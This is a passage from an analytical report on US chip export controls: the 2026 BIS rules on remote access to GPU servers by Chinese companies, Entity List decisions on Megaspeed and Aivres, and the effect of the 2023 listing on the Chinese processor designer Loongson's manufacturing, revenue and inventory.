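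The final use of many other servers is unknown. Import records list the importer and the value of a shipment but not who later used the machines, so it is impossible to say how much of the $5.6 billion was for Chinese users. The full amount should not be counted as computing power that reached China.

### The guidance of May 2026

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on buyers with foreign parents. According to Asia Times, chipmakers must obtain export licences before selling advanced computing products to any company whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies even if the company itself is elsewhere.

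The guidance concerns export licences, so it does not apply to a sale within California, even if Aivres's ultimate parent is in Jinan. It has more effect on Aivres's customers. A cloud company in Singapore with a Chinese parent needs a licence, as it already did under the product rules. An operator with no Chinese parent could keep buying servers and renting them to Chinese customers, because the licence requirement depends on who owns the buyer, not on who uses the machines.

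### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS addressed the users six months later with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works.

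Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips or servers anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines the speed of the chips with the precision of their calculations. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack counts for about 40,000 units, so around 300 chips reach the threshold. INF Tech's racks in Jakarta provide more than seven times the threshold amount.

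BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Exporters don't need a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that they report the shipment.

This exclusion does not help Aivres with its usual customers. It depends on who receives the servers, so being an American exporter is not enough. If Aivres sold another 32 racks to Indosat today, it would need a licence both because they were going to Indonesia and because it knew a Chinese company would rent them. It could still supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as it did not know of Chinese users above the threshold. If Aivres set up its own data centre in Malaysia, it could need a licence despite its Californian headquarters if its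 ultimate parent were Chinese.

The rule does not prevent Nvidia from selling to Aivres in California. BIS has instead restricted what Aivres can do with the servers afterwards. This may be more effective, because if BIS banned one company, its customers could still buy from another.

Data centres, including those in Southeast Asia, that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about the legality of past rentals, and may therefore disagree with lawyers who judged the Jakarta arrangement legal in 2025. Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

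The extent of BIS's powers was already in dispute. Republican senator Dave McCormick said that under current law BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. A bill to give it that authority passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but was still pending in the Senate in September. For new shipments, BIS has partly avoided the problem by attaching the licence to the hardware instead of the rental.

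The rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping GPU servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, though it is not clear whether the halt is temporary. She also cites a CNBC report that an unusually large number of Nvidia chips had come up for sale, probably because their owners had meant them for data centres with Chinese customers.

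### Megaspeed listed, Aivres not

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that the department regards as affiliates (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry into whether advanced chips went to China, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The listing came more than two years after the BIS inspection in Malaysia. Four departments had wanted the listing for months, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "commerce has the pen". Commerce apparently has considerable control over the timing, even though the committee decides by majority.

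Aivres is still not on the list. BIS left it out in March 2025 and again in the additions of November 2026. The omission is less of an oversight than press accounts imply, because a list that restricts exports to foreign parties is poorly suited to stopping one Californian company from buying from another. BIS could instead issue a denial order, which takes away a company's right to take part in exports, but it would normally need evidence that Aivres had broken the rules or was about to.

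It is not known whether the government has such evidence. Four officials told the New York Times that the government had begun looking into Aivres's business, but as of September 2026 it was unclear how far the government had got.

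## What the listing did to the processor designer Loongson

Loongson designs general-purpose processors, which run the ordinary software in desktop computers, servers and factory controllers. It does not sell the GPUs that companies use to train AI. Its revenue in 2025 was 635 million yuan, less than half a percent of what Inspur's server company took in. But the listing posed a greater risk to Loongson, because the rule can cover even the chips that Chinese factories make to its designs.

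Loongson grew out of a research group formed in 2001 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, according to its sustainability report for 2025. It became a company in 2008 and went public on the Shanghai stock exchange in June 2022, about eight months before BIS blacklisted it.

An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. For years Loongson used MIPS, an American instruction set, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Blacklists Chinese Tech Firms Loongson and Inspur*. In 2020 it introduced its own, LoongArch, and used it in its 3A5000 desktop processor the following year. The change freed Loongson from foreign licences, but programs built for Intel or Arm processors have to be rebuilt or translated before they run on its chips. Software support is still arriving, and Debian, an influential version of the Linux operating system,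 announced official support for LoongArch only in December 2025.

Loongson sells mainly to Chinese government offices and to industries such as energy and transport. It also sells to a market it calls "security applications", but doesn't name those customers. TechSpot reported in March 2023 that China's army used Loongson processors and that China had banned their export to Russia to protect its own supply. Inspur Group, which BIS blacklisted the same day as Loongson, is also a customer.

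### What a chip designer needs from others

Inspur's server company assembles parts that many other firms also buy, so if one supplier drops out it can try a distributor or another brand. Loongson has no factory of its own and sends its finished designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. Nobody else wants those chips, so a middleman could hardly disguise who the order was for. Loongson also can't switch foundries quickly, because it has to rework a design for each factory's process.

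It depends on other companies for at least four things, and the listing affects each of them differently.

Tom's Hardware reported that virtually all chips designed in China rely on American design programs. These programs are subject to the EAR because of their origin, so an ordinary listing already bars suppliers from sending Loongson new copies or updates without a licence, and footnote 4 adds little. A copy installed before March 2023 might still work, but without updates it would become less useful as manufacturing processes changed.

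Many chip designers license ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, and build their chips around them. In its annual report for 2025, Loongson says it has developed about a hundred kinds of block itself and does not depend on foreign licences for these or for its instruction set. If so, the listing had little effect on its access to either.

**Wafer manufacture.** Foundries make chips on silicon discs called wafers. Footnote 4 matters most at this stage because it can cover a chip made in China with American equipment.

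Loongson tests some chips itself but pays outside companies to do some of the packaging (enclosing the chips) and testing. Footnote 4 can cover the packaged chip in the same way as the wafer. It can also cover foreign-made materials, such as the small boards that chips sit on, if the supplier knows they are for Loongson.

### Do chips made in China need a US licence?

On a plain reading of the rule, many chips made for Loongson need a licence even if they never leave China. For example, if the state-owned Chinese foundry SMIC makes processors in Shanghai with American equipment and delivers them to Loongson in Beijing, it needs a licence under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) because it knows who ordered them.

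Even a chip made on a production line with only Chinese machines could need a licence if Loongson designed it with controlled American software.

Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both thought SMIC was unlikely to get a licence, and TechSpot warned that SMIC could lose American customers if it kept supplying Loongson. But BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised any factory for supplying Loongson, and production has continued. Loongson produced 1.78 million chips in 2025, 28% more than the year before. It has shipped more than a million 3A6000s, a desktop processor it launched after the listing.

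There are several possible reasons. BIS may have granted a licence without announcing it, the factories may be ignoring the rule, or they may believe that it doesn't cover their production lines. Loongson withholds the names of some suppliers as commercial secrets, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right. BIS would also struggle to check which customer receives a particular wafer inside China.

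### The processors before and after March 2023

When BIS listed Loongson, its newest processors were the four-core 3A5000 for desktops and the 16-core 3C5000 and 32-core 3D5000 for servers. Tom's Hardware said that SMIC made them with a 12-nanometre-class process. (Smaller numbers generally mean more advanced manufacturing.)

Loongson has since released the 3A6000 and the 3C6000 family of server chips, which have up to 64 cores. Both still use a process in the 10-to-19-nanometre range, which Loongson writes as "1Xnm". The 3A6000 has the same number of cores and the same top speed, 2.5 GHz, as the 3A5000. Its performance gains come from a redesigned core that can work on two streams of instructions at once. The largest server chip combines four pieces of silicon in one package.

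In an October 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange about its application to sell new shares, Loongson said it had moved the 3A5000 from an overseas production line to a standard Chinese one. It said it then adapted the 3A6000 for a Chinese line with "high" self-reliance, which presumably means less foreign equipment, and successfully produced trial chips there in 2025.

If Tom's Hardware was right about SMIC, at least part of the first move came before the listing. The second move is easier to connect with US controls, since a company has little commercial reason to redo a working chip for another factory in the same country. But government customers may prefer chips with fewer foreign inputs, so Loongson could have had a reason to move even without the listing.

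Loongson had planned to use money from its 2022 flotation to develop a processor called the 3B7000. It later added an intermediate design, the eight-core 3B6600, to suit the manufacturing available in China and the growing demand for AI functions. It told the stock exchange that securing its supply chain and adding AI functions had spread its engineers thin and slowed the original programme. This is the best evidence that restrictions on manufacturing hurt Loongson, although the company blamed geopolitical conflict in general, not the listing.

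Loongson lags behind Intel and AMD, but it is difficult to say by how much. In March 2023 TechSpot compared Loongson's chips to Intel and AMD chips from "a few generations ago". Loongson says that the core in its 3B6600 will match mainstream 7-nanometre processors, even though the chip is made with an older process. AMD began selling 7-nanometre desktop processors in 2019, so even if that is true, Loongson would be well over five years behind. The 3B6600 is not yet on sale, and Loongson's chips typically need about a year of work after the design goes to the factory.

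The company is also developing its first discrete GPU, the 9A1000. Early samples met their performance targets, according to 中财网's *龙芯中科信息化芯片回暖 自研GPU+6600系列打开增长空间* (2026), but Loongson intends the chip for graphics and running AI on local devices, not for training large models.

### Revenue and losses

The annual figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Stock Analysis' *Loongson Technology Corporation Limited (SHA:688047)* (2026), and the later ones from Loongson's filings, including its third-quarter report, 龙芯中科 (2026). All amounts are in millions of yuan. "Office and server chips" and "industrial chips" are two of the company's three lines of business. The third is boards, software and other products built around its chips.

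| Period | Revenue | Change | Net result | Office and server chips | Industrial chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,201 | +11% | Profit | 657 | – |
| 2022 | 739 | −39% | Profit | – | 276 |
| 2023 | 506 | −32% | −329 | 92 | – |
| 2024 | 504 | 0% | −625 | 269 | 90 |
| 2025 | 635 | +26% | −455 | 309 | 158 |
| January–September 2026 | 394 | +12% | −413 | – | – |

中金在线's *龙芯中科连亏3年3季 IPO募24.62亿中信证券保荐* (2026) reports three years and three quarters of consecutive losses, which means the losses began in 2023, the year of the listing. But Loongson's revenue had already fallen by 39% in 2022, so the listing cannot have started the decline.

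### Government buying and the stock of unsold chips

Loongson gave the exchange a different explanation, which does not mention the Entity List. It said that government offices cut their purchases sharply in 2022 and 2023, when its sales of office and server chips collapsed. It said that important customers in security applications then stopped buying for a time in 2023 and 2024 because of "internal management" matters, and sales of industrial chips fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024. The company was asking investors for money, so it had an interest in presenting its problems as temporary, but its account fits the figures well. The two product lines fell at different times, and both recovered while Loongson was still on the list.

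Loongson's main difficulty was finding buyers, not a shortage of chips. At the end of 2023 it held stock worth 968 million yuan, nearly twice that year's revenue. By the end of 2025 it had 4.3 million chips in stock, more than three years' sales at the current rate.

Some of that stock may be an indirect cost of US controls. Loongson says it built up supplies of the 3A5000 around the start of 2023, partly to meet expected government orders and partly to protect itself against disruption. The orders fell short, and then the 3A6000 replaced the 3A5000 as its main desktop chip. CITIC Securities (中信证券, 2026), the bank sponsoring the share sale, warns that Loongson has few orders for the older chips and may have to write off more of their value. By the end of 2025, the company had already set aside 243 million yuan to cover losses on its stock, up from 22 million two years earlier. It is impossible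 to say how much of that loss it would have avoided without the threat of sanctions, especially since it may have started stockpiling before BIS listed it.

Research costs matter more to the losses. Loongson spent over 400 million yuan a year on research from 2023 to 2025, while its gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making its products) was only 157 million in 2024 and 299 million in 2025. The factory moves added to the research costs, but probably not by much. In 2025 Loongson spent 38 million yuan, about 7% of its total research and development spending, on a project that included moving its main processors to the more self-reliant line.

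Inventory write-downs and higher spending on research and sales also help explain the latest results. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 14%, but the loss nearly doubled to 189 million yuan.

This evidence does not show what Loongson could have sold with access to better factories. An unlisted Chinese designer could still order an ordinary processor from a foreign foundry, and a faster chip might have won Loongson more customers outside government. The evidence also cannot separate any sales lost to the listing from the effect of wider US controls on chipmaking equipment, which hold back Chinese foundries whether or not their customers are listed.

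Loongson now wants to use a single-digit-nanometre process. In August 2026 it planned to raise up to 2.3 billion yuan, mostly for this, but by November the figure was 1.62 billion, according to 中财网's *龙芯中科定增加码Xnm芯片 自主可控逻辑强化* (2026). Footnote 4 could matter more for the new chips than for the existing ones, because fewer factories can make the new ones. 中信证券 mentions the listing as a risk and says Loongson could face harsher sanctions as it starts licensing its technology to others and expands into more competitive markets. It also warns that advanced manufacturing capacity may become scarcer.

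### Did the listing speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of export controls often argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by forcing customers to buy from them. Zhang (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, published in the state-run Global Times, citing strong results at Chinese AI and memory chip companies. Loongson should be a good test of the argument, since it promotes its independence from foreign technology more than most of its rivals do.

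Loongson's sales give little support to the argument that the listing helped the company. Its revenue in 2025 was still 47% below its 2021 level. China's policy of replacing foreign chips in government offices probably accounts for much of Loongson's business, but the policy was already bringing in large orders before 2023. Sales have since risen and fallen with rounds of government purchasing. Some customers may have chosen Loongson because of US sanctions, but too few to make up for the orders it lost.

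Other Chinese chip companies have done far better than Loongson. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports that revenue at Cambricon, which designs AI chips, rose by 104% in the third quarter of 2026. BIS had given a unit of Cambricon the same footnote as Loongson, so demand for AI chips explains the difference between them much better than being on the list does. *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand, but growth slows* (Li, 2026) reports rapid growth at Hygon, a closer rival that sells general-purpose processors as well as AI chips. Hygon's overall revenue does not show how much of that growth came from general-purpose processors.

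The argument has more support in how Loongson makes its chips. US restrictions very probably encouraged it to move manufacturing to China and then to a production line with less foreign technology. But Loongson had adopted its own instruction set more than two years before the listing, so BIS reinforced a strategy the company was already following.
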